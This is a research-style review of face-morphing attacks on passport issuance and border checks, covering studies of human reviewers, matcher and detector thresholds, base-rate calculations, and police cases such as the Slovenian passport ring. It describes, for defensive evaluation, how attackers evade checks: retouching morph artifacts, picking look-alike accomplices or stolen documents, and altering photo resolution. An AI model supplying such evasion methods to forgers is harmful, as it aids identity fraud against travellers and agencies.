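Better software may make the officer's task harder, because its remaining false matches are between people who look very alike. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues tested this in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm* (2026), using 801 untrained volunteers and false matches from four commercial matchers. The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the pairs of strangers that would pass a threshold of one false match in 1,000 but not one in 10,000, and 21% of the pairs that would pass even at one in 100,000. They also failed to confirm a third of the genuine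 pairs. The study used no morphs, but a morph that has already fooled a strict matcher will probably look convincing to a person too.

### What a warning achieves

In their first experiment, Robertson, Kramer and Burton asked 28 people, mostly students, to act as passport officers. Each person saw 49 pairs of photos, one of a traveller and one in a passport, and decided whether they matched. The participants were not told about morphs. They accepted 68% of the morphs that blended two faces equally, compared with 8% of photos of a different person.

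The researchers then repeated the test with 42 new people. This time they explained morphing, told participants to look for signs such as the ghostly outline of another face, and added "morph" as a possible answer. Acceptance of equal blends fell to 21%.

*Detecting morphed passport photos* (Robertson, Mungall and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up study, found a similar gain. It asked 80 people to pick out morphs from sets of ten photos. Participants spotted about 48% of the morphs at first. Those who then read a page of tips spotted 71%, and those who also practised with feedback spotted 79%. False alarms fell from about 25% to 7% in both groups, so people had become better at telling the photos apart, rather than just calling more of them morphs.

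However, the morphs in both studies still had the double hairlines and ghost outlines that automatic blending leaves behind, and the tips described exactly these flaws. Kramer and colleagues repeated the 2018 experiment with another 80 people, after removing the flaws in Photoshop and rewriting the tips to match. Accuracy did not improve. When asked in the practice task to choose the morph from two photos, people were right 51% of the time, compared with 89% for the unedited morphs.

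In a second experiment, Kramer and colleagues showed 40 people photos one at a time, half of which were morphs. People who had read the tips were right 57.1% of the time, compared with 53.7% for those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance. *Improving face morph detection with the pairs training effect* (Flack, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) cites a similar result from Nightingale, Agarwal and Farid, whose participants improved from 54% to 60% after training. Real attackers have good reason to retouch their morphs, so these small gains are a better guide than the large ones to how much training helps in practice.

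### Face to face

The experiment by Kramer and colleagues that most resembles a border check took place on a university campus. Students approached 1,410 strangers, showed each a passport-sized photo and asked, "Is the image a photo of me?" The photo was a genuine picture of the student, a picture of someone who looked similar, or an equal blend of the two.

The strangers accepted 83% of the genuine photos, 16% of the photos of somebody else and 49% of the morphs. An attack works only if the morph passes for both people, and the 49% figure overstates how often this happened. Nineteen morphs were tested with both people in them, and most passed noticeably more often for one than for the other.

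Before mentioning morphs, the students asked whether there was any reason not to accept the picture as an identity photo. Of the 470 people shown a morph, 15 mentioned editing or computer manipulation and another 14 said the face or hair looked odd, 6% in total. The students then gave people a sheet of tips and asked directly whether the photo was a morph. People said yes to 64% of the morphs, but also to 36% of the genuine photos.

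### Professionals

*Humans Vs. Algorithms*, by Makrushin, Neubert and Dittmann, summarises a 2016 study in which Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni compared 44 border guards with 543 other people. The guards accepted 92% of genuine pairs and 75% of pairs with a morph, while the others accepted 88% and 58%. The guards may have accepted more of both because nearly every photo they see at work is genuine.

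Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection*, ran a much larger test with professionals from more than 40 countries. In the paired task, 469 professionals and 103 students each judged 400 pairs, consisting of a trusted photo and a suspect one. Some of the trusted photos came from a real passport gate. In the single-image task, 410 professionals judged 180 photos with nothing to compare them with. Average scores were:

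| Group | Number in the paired task | Paired task | Single-image task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face comparison experts | 44 | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| Document examiners, second line | 40 | 68.6% | 62.6% |
| Document examiners, third line | 30 | 65.7% | 61.5% |
| Border guards | 30 | 64.7% | 55.2% |
| Case handlers for passports and visas | 150 | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Identity experts at embassies, police and ID offices | 53 | 63.1% | 57.2% |
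| Document examiners, first line | 38 | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Students | 103 | 56.9% | not tested |

Random guessing would give 50%. Every professional group beat the students, and having a trusted photo helped. The length of a person's training in face comparison made no significant difference: in the paired task, people with no such training averaged 62.8% and those with more than five years of it averaged 62.5%. Second-line document examiners scored about eight points higher than the first line, while the third line, the most senior, scored only five points higher. A later summary, EINSTEIN Consortium's *Man vs Machine* (2026), wrongly attributes the eight-point lead to the most senior examiners.

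The scores in the table call for caution, because 384 of the 400 pairs contained a morph. Godage and colleagues define accuracy as the average of the share of morphs caught and the share of genuine photos passed. But the published individual scores, such as 19.75% and 99.5%, are all multiples of 0.25%, which suggests that they are the percentage of the 400 pairs answered correctly. Scored that way, someone who called every photo a morph would get 96%. One of the algorithms in the study did this, and Godage and colleagues gave it 50% under their definition.

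A high score in the paired task may therefore reflect suspicion as much as skill. The single-image task has a milder version of the same problem, because 120 of the 180 photos were morphs. Answering "morph" for every photo would score 67%, higher than any professional group's average.

The mix of photos may also explain why scores rose during the study. The average went from 57.5% in the first hundred pairs to 69.5% in the last hundred. Godage and colleagues take this as a sign that practice helps, but the participants could see their running score, so they could have learned that "morph" was usually the right answer. In a control experiment by Flack and colleagues, 72 people judged three sets of photos, half of them morphs, without feedback. They did not improve, scoring 60%, 57% and 57%.

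The separate error rates are more informative than the scores. For digital pairs without retouching, professionals missed 39% of the morphs and flagged 37% of the genuine photos. The better of the two algorithms tested on the same pairs caught every morph and flagged 4% of the genuine photos.

### Choosing the right people

Some people in every study did far better than the average. In the 2017 study, individuals spotted between one and seven of the seven equal blends they saw (14% to 100%), though with so few images some of the spread is luck. In the larger study, 12 of the 44 face comparison experts scored above 90%, but another scored below 24%.

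Police forces look for people who are unusually good with faces, known as super-recognisers. *Solving the Border Control Problem* (Bobak, Dowsett and Bate, 2016) found that seven super-recognisers beat ordinary people on two face-matching tests that resembled border checks. *Face Recognition by Metropolitan Police Super-Recognisers* (Robertson, Noyes and colleagues, 2016) found the same for four London police officers. Both groups were small, and neither study involved morphs.

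Matching faces and spotting morphs may be partly separate skills. In the 2017 study, people who were better at noticing that two ordinary photos showed different people tended to spot more morphs, but the correlation was modest (0.36). Skill at confirming that two photos showed the same person was unrelated to spotting morphs. Some people with perfect matching scores were very poor at spotting morphs.

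*Does the 'super recogniser' advantage extend to the detection of digitally manipulated faces?* (Busch, Davis and colleagues, 2024) compared 89 super-recognisers more directly with 92 other people. Both groups looked at pairs of photos for 15 seconds and decided whether the suspect one was altered. The super-recognisers did better, both when half of the suspect photos were altered and when a quarter were. Only about half of the altered photos were morphs, and the rest were retouched or had a swapped face, so the super-recognisers' lead on morphs alone could be larger or smaller.

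Davis, Robertson and colleagues (2025) report in the journal version, *The super‐recogniser advantage extends to the detection of digitally manipulated faces*, that matching ability, people's ratings of their own skill and their response times together explained just over 20% of the differences in detection. An agency choosing examiners would therefore probably do better to test them on well-made morphs than to rely on a general face test. Skill with morphs may not carry over to other attacks either. *Individual differences in face perception and person recognition* describes work by Sanders and Jenkins, who found that the ability to spot lifelike masks was unrelated to other face-matching skills.

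Agencies can also combine examiners' judgments. If seven examiners are each right 64% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. Real examiners are likely to miss the same well-made morphs, which would reduce the gain. Flack and colleagues found that pairs of people who discussed each photo did better than individuals, and that the weaker partner still did better when working alone afterwards.

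Another option is to ask people only about the cases where the software is unsure. Ibsen, Nichols and colleagues (2024) study this approach in *Conditional face image manipulation detection*. According to the EINSTEIN Consortium, the combination can outperform either the software or the examiner alone.

### When morphs are rare

Morphs made up between a tenth and nearly all of the photos in these experiments, but they are presumably a tiny fraction of those at a passport office. After a talk on the large study at NIST's *International Face Performance Conference (IFPC) 2022*, Una Kelly asked whether examiners might do worse when morphs are that rare. Kiran Raja, one of the study's researchers, replied that they had analysed both misses and false alarms to account for this. Kelly answered that the error rates themselves would be different, and "probably worse", if people knew that hardly any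 of the images were morphs.

Kelly's point seems right, at least for misses. Reporting the two rates separately keeps the mix of photos from distorting the calculation, but the mix can still change how people behave. An examiner who flagged 36% of genuine applicants, as the people on campus did after reading the tips, would soon learn to flag far fewer.

A rough calculation shows what this would cost. Suppose each photo gives an examiner some degree of suspicion, and that the suspicion caused by genuine photos and by morphs follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The campus results then fix the distance between the curves, and raising the level of suspicion needed to flag a photo has these effects:

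| Genuine photos flagged | Morphs caught |
|---|---|
| 36% (measured) | 64% (measured) |
| 10% | 29% |
| 1% | 5% |

The professionals' error rates in the large study give slightly lower figures. The calculation uses group averages, so it understates what the best individuals could do. Still, the 5% figure is close to the 6% of people on campus who noticed something odd about a morph before anyone warned them. A leading differential detector in NIST's test catches roughly 72% of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1%, though on different photos.

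Officers at a real desk have some advantages over participants in an experiment. They can question the applicant, look at older photos on file and take longer over a doubtful case, and they have caught some real morphs. Godage and colleagues add that participants may have tried harder than usual because they knew it was a test, or less hard because nothing depended on the answer. But in practice, examiners judging the photo alone would probably catch fewer morphs and stop fewer honest applicants than the experiments suggest.

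## What a fixed threshold means when attacks are rare

Published error rates for matchers and detectors are measured on sets of test images. To predict what will happen in service, an operator also needs to know how attackers differ from the people in the test and how many attackers there are relative to honest users.

### Random strangers and chosen ones

A false match rate of one in 10,000 is an average over random pairs of different people. Most such pairs are easy to tell apart, because about half are a man and a woman and many others differ in age or race. Suppose that one random pair in ten has the same sex, the same race and a similar age, and that only these pairs produce false matches. A matcher that wrongly accepts one random pair in 10,000 then wrongly accepts one in 1,000 of the similar pairs.

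The US Department of Homeland Security found about this ratio when it tested how well commercial systems match selfies to identity documents. In Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*, Yevgeniy Sirotin, one of the researchers, gives the rule of thumb that impostors of the same gender and race and a similar age raise the false match rate about tenfold. The department's target was a false match rate of one in 10,000. Against random impostors, four of the 14 systems had rates at least three times the target. Against similar impostors, ten were too permissive. Sirotin advises operators without demographic data to aim for a false match rate a tenth of the one they want.

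The department repeated the test with 16 systems and published the results in 2026. Similar impostors succeeded 11 times as often as random ones on the median system, and only seven systems had acceptable rates against them, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Three kept the rate below 0.01%, the department's goal. The vendor Shufti described its 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons of similar people as strong resistance, although that rate, 0.02%, is twice the goal.

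Some vendors seem to follow Sirotin's advice already. Paravision's *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud* gives false match counts for the systems that met all the ordinary goals, in nearly eight million comparisons of different people. Paravision's system made 26 false matches and the others made between 60 and 146. These rates, about one in 300,000 to one in 55,000, are well below the one in 10,000 that the rules allow. Paravision's system still rejected fewer than 0.08% of genuine users, so for the best products the extra strictness causes few extra rejections.

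The false match rate rises tenfold when an impostor happens to share the victim's sex, race and age. A thief who can choose among victims has a better chance. With 100 documents stolen from random people and a false match rate of one in 10,000, the chance that at least one document matches the thief is about 1%. If all 100 belong to people of the thief's own sex, race and age, the chance is about 10%. The thief could also run the photos through an openly available face matcher at home to guess which one is most likely to work.

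The size of the increase also depends on who uses the system. In Grother's *Face Recognition* (2026), one matcher had a nominal false match rate of about one in 33,000 at a single worldwide threshold. Among men aged 20 to 35, the rate was about one in 24,000 for pairs born in Poland and one in 1,550 for pairs born in Ghana. In 2019 NIST found that false match rates often varied between demographic groups by a factor of ten, and sometimes by more than 100. An operator who calibrates a threshold on a mixed crowd can therefore get a much higher false match rate at a gate where most travellers come from one region.

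### Twins, sisters and morphs

Relatives are the extreme case. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 9a*, ran matchers on 5,938 photos of 698 pairs of twins. They set each threshold so that one in 10,000 comparisons of unrelated people of the same sex would pass. The five accurate matchers they highlight matched identical twins to each other more than 99% of the time and same-sex fraternal twins 78% to 85% of the time. Brother-sister twins matched in 3% to 16% of comparisons. The few matchers that rejected identical twins also failed to match photos of the same person.

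Hanaoka and colleagues conclude that raising the threshold enough to keep twins out would reject too many genuine users for the system to be of any use. A handful of scores from one Idemia matcher show why. Most come from Grother (2025), in *Biometrics for Digital Identity*, and the Lennon score comes from the 2026 slides:

| Photos compared | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| One twin and the other | 9,397 |
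| John Lennon and John Lennon, about five years apart | 6,804 |
| Morph and one of the people in it | 6,458 |
| Mei Ngan of NIST and her sister | 4,883 |
| Morph and the other person in it | 4,215 |

All five scores would pass a threshold that accepts fewer than one in two million comparisons of strangers, which is 200 times stricter than NIST's rule for remote identity checks. A threshold high enough to separate the twins would also reject the two pictures of Lennon. But a threshold of 5,000 would accept Lennon and reject both the sister and one of the morph's two contributors, so the contributors could not use the morph to share a passport. These are single examples, and a poorly lit gate photo compared with an old passport photo would score lower than the two pictures of Lennon. Still, they suggest an operator can get some protection from a threshold far stricter than the usual target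 for strangers.

### Ten morphs in a million travellers

The other missing fact is how common attacks are. Suppose ten in a million travellers carry a passport with a morphed photo. At the 72% detection and 1% false alarm rate that Biometric Update reported for a leading differential detector, a border agency would catch about seven of the ten morphs and flag about 10,000 honest travellers.

If x is the share of travellers with a morph, d the share of morphs that the detector catches and f the false alarm rate, then

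share of alarms that are real = xd / (xd + (1 − x)f)

With x = 0.00001, d = 0.72 and f = 0.01, the answer is about 0.07%, or one alarm in 1,390.

Nobody knows x. Grother writes that the share of attackers on biometric systems in general is not zero, and suggests 0.01% or 0.1%, which would be 100 or 1,000 in a million. The table below repeats the calculation for these numbers and a false alarm rate of 0.3%, the one NIST uses to rank detectors. It assumes a detection rate of 60% at that false alarm rate, which may be pessimistic, because Grother's 2025 slides show a secunet detector finding four out of five morphs at a false alarm rate of 0.5%.

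| Morphs per million travellers | False alarm rate | Morphs caught | False alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 7 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,390 |
| 10 | 0.3% | 6 | 3,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 100 | 1% | 72 | 10,000 | 1 in 140 |
| 100 | 0.3% | 60 | 3,000 | 1 in 51 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 720 | 9,990 | 1 in 15 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 600 | 2,997 | 1 in 6 |

The right threshold depends heavily on the number of morphs. Moving from 0.3% to 1% adds about 7,000 false alarms however many morphs there are. If there are 1,000 morphs, the change catches another 120, which means investigating 58 false alarms for each extra morph caught. If there are ten, it catches about one more, and the figure is nearly 6,000.

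The agency could not tell which case it is in by counting alarms. At a 1% false alarm rate, a rise from ten morphs to 100 would increase the total from about 10,007 alarms to about 10,071, well within the random variation. Even 1,000 morphs would add only 7%, and a change in the lighting at the gates could easily do the same. The agency has to investigate the alarms to learn how many morphs caused.

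A small pilot would not settle the matter either. Suppose the agency runs the detector on 100,000 travellers, investigates all 1,000 or so alarms and finds no morphs. That would rule out a rate of 1,000 morphs per million travellers, but by the rule of three used earlier for liveness tests, and allowing for the 28% of morphs that the detector misses, there could still be about 40 per million.

If a second check had the same error rates but made independent mistakes, it would cut the 10,000 false alarms to 100 and still flag five of the ten morphs, so about one alarm in 20 would be real. Ngan and Grother recommend several checks for this reason, including comparisons with the applicant's earlier photos and a search of the whole database. But the checks are unlikely to be independent, because all of them may flag an honest traveller with a ten-year-old photo.

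### Review capacity at the passport office

Grother's 2026 slides describe a threshold as something the system's owner sets to carry out a policy. In Ngan and Grother's first example, a passport office, the threshold depends largely on the number of staff. The agency estimates how common morphs are, but it then sets the threshold high enough that the review team can handle each day's false alarms.

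If an office receives 20,000 applications a day and can investigate 60, its false alarm rate can't exceed 0.3%. This limit doesn't depend on the number of morphs or the harm that each one does. If applications double before the summer holidays and the team stays the same size, the rate has to fall to 0.15%, and the detector will miss more morphs during the busiest months. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the best differential detector of 2022 missed every morph in NIST's test.

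Alarms are useful only if someone investigates them, so it makes sense to limit them to what the staff can handle. Too many alarms may also lead an agency to give up on the detector. In Biometric Update's *Face morphing threat to biometric identity credentials trustworthiness a growing problem* (2020), Ngan says, "We don't want the system owners turning the capability off," and the article cites a poll in which operators wanted a false alarm rate below 1%. Ngan and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that a detector with no false alarms would be better than nothing even if it missed most morphs.

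But an agency can also choose how many alarms it has the staff to investigate. If an investigation takes ten minutes, 10,000 false alarms take about 1,700 hours, roughly one officer's working year for every million travellers. An agency that thinks catching seven morphs a year is worth an officer's salary should hire the officer instead of raising the threshold. Investigations may well take longer than ten minutes, since Ngan and Grother's procedure for a flagged traveller includes a new high-quality photo, a search for missing scars or moles and several more software comparisons. A quick look by an officer would take less time but achieve little, because people are poor at spotting good morphs.

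### Loosening the matcher at the gate

Ngan and Grother's second example is a passport gate with many travellers and little fraud. A morph detector there would turn back more honest travellers, so the agency might loosen the matcher to compensate.

Loosening the matcher can offset the detector's false alarms only if the matcher is rejecting enough honest travellers to begin with. If it rejects 3% and the detector flags another 1%, the total is about 4%, and the agency would have to get the matcher down to about 2% to return to 3%. But the five matchers in the study of twins rejected only 0.2% of genuine mugshot pairs, and Biometric Update reports about the same median for the department's first selfie test. With a matcher that good, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would cause five times as many rejections as the matcher, and no amount of loosening could offset them.

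The trade may still be worth making where the matcher's threshold has room to loosen. Suppose the agency relaxes the false match rate from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the Frontex limit. The rate for impostors of the same sex, race and age would rise from about one in 1,000 to one in 100. If the detector stops seven morphs in a million travellers, about 800 such impostors among the same travellers would cancel the gain. The looser matcher would probably also accept more morphs, which this calculation ignores. Siblings and twins make little difference because most of them get through at either setting.

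The agency could instead skip morph detection for passports from countries that take the photo in front of an official. If 60% of the travellers came from such countries, the number of false alarms would fall from 10,000 to 4,000, and the agency would miss no additional morphs as long as those countries' photos contained none. This is a better trade-off than loosening the matcher. Passports issued before a country changed its procedure can remain valid for years, so the agency would have to keep checking them.

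### Remote enrolment

In the third example, people apply from home, and if the software flags someone, the agency sends them to a staffed office. Ngan and Grother suggest a low threshold here, which catches more morphs but also flags more honest people.

secunet advertises two thresholds for its detector. With 100,000 applicants and 100 morphs, the lower threshold would catch 94 morphs instead of 82, but it would send about 4,000 honest people to an office instead of 1,000. These figures are probably optimistic for remote use, because the detector needs a trusted photo for comparison and a selfie from the applicant's own phone may not be one.

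A high false alarm rate is easier to tolerate here because the office can take a new photo under supervision, and nobody has to decide whether the old one was a morph. But the burden shifts from the agency to the applicants, some of whom may live far from an office or be unable to travel. Ngan and Grother say the approach assumes in-person enrolment is widely available. An agency that doesn't count the applicants' time could easily set the threshold too low.

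### When the photos change and the threshold does not

In 2020 Ngan and colleagues tested single-image morph detectors on photos of different resolutions without changing the threshold. At higher resolution the detectors raised fewer false alarms but missed more morphs, and at lower resolution they did the reverse. The size of the shift varied between detectors, and some showed none.

An agency could easily misread such a shift. Suppose a passport office buys better scanners and the number of alarms falls. The detector may be missing more morphs than before, but it would seem to have improved, because a missed morph leaves no record. An applicant who can choose the resolution of an uploaded photo could cause the same shift deliberately.

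Grother's 2026 slides show that very small images can give high similarity scores for different people, and that the false match rate and the false non-match rate both rise as the head turns away from the camera. A gate that accepts low-quality images to keep the queue moving may therefore let in more strangers than its threshold was set to allow, and turn away more genuine travellers. Grother's remedy is to keep such images out of the matcher.

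Differential detectors raise more false alarms as passport photos get older, so ageing mainly affects honest users. Suppose a detector flags 0.5% of honest travellers whose photos are less than five years old and 2% of the rest. If the two groups are the same size, the overall false alarm rate is 1.25%, two and a half times the rate in a test on recent photos alone.

A new photo taken at the inspection desk only partly resolves this. Ngan and Grother explain that an investigator should expect the passport photo to match the new photo better than it matched the gate's image, and the gate and desk images, taken the same day, to match each other best. If the passport photo still scores much lower against the new photo than is usual for two photos of the same person, and the passport is fairly new, the passport photo may be a morph. If the passport is nearly ten years old, the low score might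 be due to age alone.

### What an operator needs from a test

An operator can measure the false alarm rate by running the detector over its own recent photos. Nearly all of them are genuine, so a few undetected morphs hardly affect the result. The operator can then pick a threshold that produces no more alarms than it can investigate, and repeat the measurement whenever the cameras, scanners, software or mix of travellers changes.

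An office can't measure the miss rate this way, because it doesn't know which photos are morphs. Somebody has to make morphs by several methods, put them through the same printers, scanners and compression as real applications, and count how many the detector misses at the threshold the office uses. With invented numbers, a useful result might be that at 60 false alarms a day, the detector misses 20% of landmark morphs sent as files, 45% of the same morphs after scanning and 70% of diffusion morphs. An office would learn much more from this than from "72% at 1%", including that it should worry about scanned photos.

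NIST comes closest to this by reporting a separate miss rate for each set of morphs, but an agency may need a different threshold to reach the same false alarm rate on its own photos. For matchers, the equivalent figure is the false match rate against people of the same sex, race and age, which the Department of Homeland Security now reports alongside the rate for random strangers.

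## Police cases and surveys of agencies

How many of a detector's alarms are real depends largely on how many morphs are in circulation. The direct evidence on this is a few cases that police, companies and journalists have described, and some surveys of agencies about how many morphs they had found.

### A forged photo and a genuine passport

*Facial Morphing* (Idemia, 2018) dates the first known case to 2013, when a traveller showed Germany's federal police a British passport with a morphed photo. A forger had blended the owner's face with the traveller's and fixed the result over the original photo with a laminate. The British authorities had issued the passport with a genuine photo, so the chip presumably still held the owner's unaltered photo. The forger probably used a morph instead of a plain photo of the traveller so that the printed photo would resemble the one on the chip if an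 officer compared them.

The 2018 case was the kind of attack the Bologna researchers had imagined. A member of the Peng collective, a German activist group, applied for a passport with a blend of their own face and that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief. The passport office issued a genuine passport. The case came to light when Der Spiegel reported it on 22 September 2018, not through any official check. The case shows that a passport office can accept a morph, but Mogherini had no part in the stunt, so nobody tested whether both people could cross a border with the passport.

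By then at least four European countries had found genuine passports with morphed photos, all by chance, according to Idemia. The company thought it very likely that these were a tiny part of an enormous problem, though it had an interest in saying so because it sells equipment for taking passport photos on site. The chance discoveries suggest that other morphs went unnoticed, but they can't show how many.

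Idemia also describes a way to combine a morphed application photo with forgery. An accomplice applies with a morph weighted 70:30 towards the accomplice's face, and the impostor later alters the printed photo to look more like their own face. Police who found such a passport might record it as a forgery and never examine the photo on the chip.

### Slovenian passports for Canada

The best-documented criminal case involves Slovenian passports that a gang sold to Albanian travellers. Matjaž Torkar, deputy commander of the airport police station at Brnik, near Ljubljana, described it at NIST's 2022 face recognition conference. According to Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics, but measures are improving* (2022), the cases seem to have begun in 2020, when officers caught several passengers from the same flight. The passengers had already got through automated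 gates, but a Polish border guard stopped one of them. The customers had paid €15,000 to €30,000 each and hoped to claim refugee status in Canada.

The gang sold the passport together with an itinerary through Vienna and Warsaw, according to *Morphing Attack Detection - State of the Art and Challenges* (2023), lecture slides by Christoph Busch, a biometrics professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. Slovenia, Austria and Poland are all in the Schengen area, which has no routine passport checks at its internal borders, so travellers would normally face their first full check when leaving Warsaw for Canada. Torkar had reported more than 40 cases in the 12 months to September 2021. Forty customers paying the lowest price would have brought in €600,000.

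In written answers that NIST (2022) posted from the conference, Torkar explained that the gang found accomplices for its customers by looking for Slovenian citizens one at a time and comparing their faces with the customers' faces. Researchers who pair similar-looking people in their test morphs have had little evidence that criminals do the same. This case makes the laboratory match rates more credible as a guide to real attacks, though Torkar did not say how close the resemblance was.

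EU passports store two fingerprints as well as a face image. Investigators obtained two of the passports, read the prints from the chips and found that they matched the real owner. Torkar said this helped in prosecuting the Slovenian citizen. The match ties the owner to the application, which makes it hard to blame an identity thief. Checking the prints at the border could also have exposed the travellers, since the prints belonged to somebody else. Busch asked whether anyone had checked them in Poland, but Torkar spoke only about the later investigation.

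This case is the strongest evidence that morphing works outside the laboratory, because passport offices accepted the photos and automated gates accepted the travellers. We can't calculate a success rate from it, because nobody knows how many applications the gang made, how many customers reached Canada, or how many morphs failed at a gate and led only to a quick look by an officer.

The 40 cases are also weak evidence of how common morphs are elsewhere. They seem to come largely from one business, and the police could trace them once a guard had noticed one passenger. If the guard had been less alert, the official count might have stayed at zero for months.

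*A Methodology for Detecting Face Morphing Using One-to-Many Face Recognition Algorithms*, by Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, cites Torkar's November 2022 talk for a total of over 40 cases since 2020, about the same number as 14 months earlier. Such counts are hard to interpret. The arrests may have ended the scheme, the gang may have moved to another country's passports or improved its morphs, or Torkar may have repeated the older figure.

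Busch believes the trade extends beyond Albania. In Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport*, he says people in Mali buy passports that belong to European citizens of about the same age and skin colour and carry a morphed photo. The article gives no number of cases for Mali.

### A mask and a wig

Police and court records of presentation attacks also exist, but two of the best-known cases are poor tests of face verification software.

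In October 2010 a man in his early twenties boarded an Air Canada flight from Hong Kong to Vancouver wearing a silicone mask of an elderly white man. According to a Canada Border Services Agency alert that CNN published, he had probably swapped boarding passes with an American passenger in his fifties. He took off the mask in the washroom during the flight, the airline's security staff alerted border officers, and he claimed refugee status. The mask fooled airline staff rather than a matcher or a liveness detector, and the case might never have been recorded if he had kept it on.

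In 2022 US federal prosecutors charged a New Jersey man with claiming California unemployment benefits in other people's names. They accused him of passing remote identity checks by the company ID.me with forged driving licences that showed his own face, in some cases with a wig. If so, the matcher correctly found that the selfie and the licence showed the same person, and the check failed because it did not detect the forged licence. He would not have needed the wig for the match, but it could have made the photo fit the name on the licence better or made it harder to notice that one man was behind several claims.

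Neither case would count as a successful presentation attack in a laboratory test of a complete face verification system. Prosecutors charge people with fraud or immigration offences and may not care which component of a system failed. A search of police records for liveness failures would therefore return some cases that didn't involve one and miss others that did.

### How many morphs agencies say they have found

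When asked at a conference in October 2019 whether anyone was recording morphing cases at borders, Uwe Seidel of Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office said he knew of between five and ten, according to Frontex's *International Conference on Biometrics for Borders* (2020). He thought this understated the problem. Countries shared cases bilaterally, and there was no central database.

Later counts of morphing cases have varied widely. iMARS, an EU-funded research project on morphing that began in 2020, surveyed 20 agencies in 19 countries, including passport offices, border services and police forces. Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing* reports that about half had never found a morph and the rest had found one to five. People rather than software had spotted most of them.

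Polls at NIST's conferences gave much higher numbers. In 2020, Biometric Update reported on an audience poll that asked how many morphs people's country or organisation had detected in five years. A poll at the 2025 conference covered only 2024, and Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing* gives the highest answers. Busch's slides from June 2023 mention more than 1,000 reported cases, and Science Norway attributes a similar total to border inspectors around Europe.

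| Who answered | Period | Morphs found |
|---|---|---|
| Uwe Seidel, German criminal police | up to October 2019 | 5 to 10 known cases at borders |
| Audience at NIST's 2020 conference | previous five years | 61% said 1 to 10, 10% said 51 to 500, 15% said over 500 |
| Slovenian airport police | year to September 2021 | more than 40 |
| 20 agencies, iMARS survey | ever | about half none, the rest 1 to 5 |
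| Christoph Busch, for Europe | up to June 2023 | over 1,000 |
| 112 people at NIST's 2025 conference | 2024 | 10 people said over 200, another 6 said at least 50 |

The iMARS answers total between about 10 and 50 morphs across 19 countries. A single Slovenian police station found more than 40 in a year. If every respondent in 2025 represented a different organisation, the 16 highest answers alone would total at least 2,300 morphs in one year.

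The 2020 poll is the hardest to believe. Another question in it drew 180 responses. If this one drew as many, the 15% who reported more than 500 cases would be 27 people. If each came from a different organisation, the total would be more than 13,500 cases. A year earlier, a German police specialist knew of at most ten cases.

### Why the counts disagree

Some of the gap probably comes from what people count as a morph. The forged British passport of 2013 would count if any blended photo does, but not if a passport office must have accepted the photo. Remote applications add more doubtful cases. Prince reports in *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection* that Australia's immigration department has seen apparent morphs in selfies sent to its visa app but can't be certain they are morphs.

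Other kinds of photo editing are much more common than morphing. In the iMARS survey, no agency reported more than five morphs, but some had recorded over a hundred cases of other image manipulation. A conference attendee who counted any altered photo as a morph could easily have chosen one of the highest answers in NIST's polls.

The polls also counted people, while iMARS counted agencies. Several people from the same agency may each report its total. In the extreme case, if all ten people who said over 200 in 2025 worked for one organisation and the other six for another, their answers could represent as few as about 250 morphs. Conference audiences also include companies, which may see attacks on many customers, and people whose agencies sent them because they already had a problem with morphing. An organisation that has never seen a morph has less reason to send anyone.

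The third difference is how agencies look for morphs. In the iMARS survey, most agencies that found any relied on people to spot them by eye. In the campus experiment by Kramer and colleagues, only 6% of people noticed anything odd about a morph before morphing was mentioned. Agencies that answered "none" may have had no morphs or missed all of them.

Agencies with detection software can overcount morphs. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate raises about 200 alarms on 20,000 genuine photos. A respondent who counted alarms instead of confirmed cases would report 200 morphs for an agency that had found none. Neither poll's published results separate alarms from confirmed cases.

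The Slovenian figure is the most reliable of the six because Torkar said police had confirmed every image as a morph and identified the user and the owner of each passport. Busch's total is plausible for Europe over several years, but he gives no breakdown by country, year or method of discovery, so nobody can check it for double counting. The conference polls suggest that some organisations see many suspicious photos, but they are not good evidence of hundreds of morphed passports.

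Some agencies also have reasons not to disclose what they find, which would lower every one of these counts.

### From morphs found to morphs in circulation

Even a perfect count of discovered morphs would not give the prevalence. That depends on the share of morphs that agencies discover:

morphs in circulation ≈ morphs found / share of morphs found

If an agency has found ten morphs and its staff notice half of all morphs, there are about 20 in total. The total is about 170 if they notice 6%, and 2,000 if they notice one in 200. Morphs that a person finds by eye are likely to be less convincing than those that get through, so an agency can't estimate the share its staff notice by testing staff on the morphs it has already caught.

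Trends in detections are just as ambiguous. Olivier Onidi of the European Commission told the Frontex conference that detections of false identities had risen by 25% in 2019. He attributed this partly to better checks and partly to new ways of falsifying documents, including morphing. Better checks would raise the number of detections even if the amount of fraud stayed the same.

Ngan and Grother write that the prevalence of morphs is "difficult to quantify without technical means for detection". At a workshop in 2025, Busch said about the frequency of the attacks, "No-one can answer this question. It is impossible to answer."

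Busch is right about the existing reports, because counting known cases and polling conference audiences cannot reveal the morphs that nobody noticed. His figure of over 1,000 is consistent with this, since it counts only reported cases. But NIST's wording leaves open that someone with a detector could do better, and that seems right too. An agency could estimate the rate by thoroughly checking a random sample of passports, without finding every morph in circulation.

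### Checking a random sample

An agency could select travellers at random at the border, take a good live photo of each, compare it with the passport photo and investigate every alarm until it had an explanation. Inviting randomly chosen passport holders to come in for a new photo would not work well, because people with something to hide would stay away.

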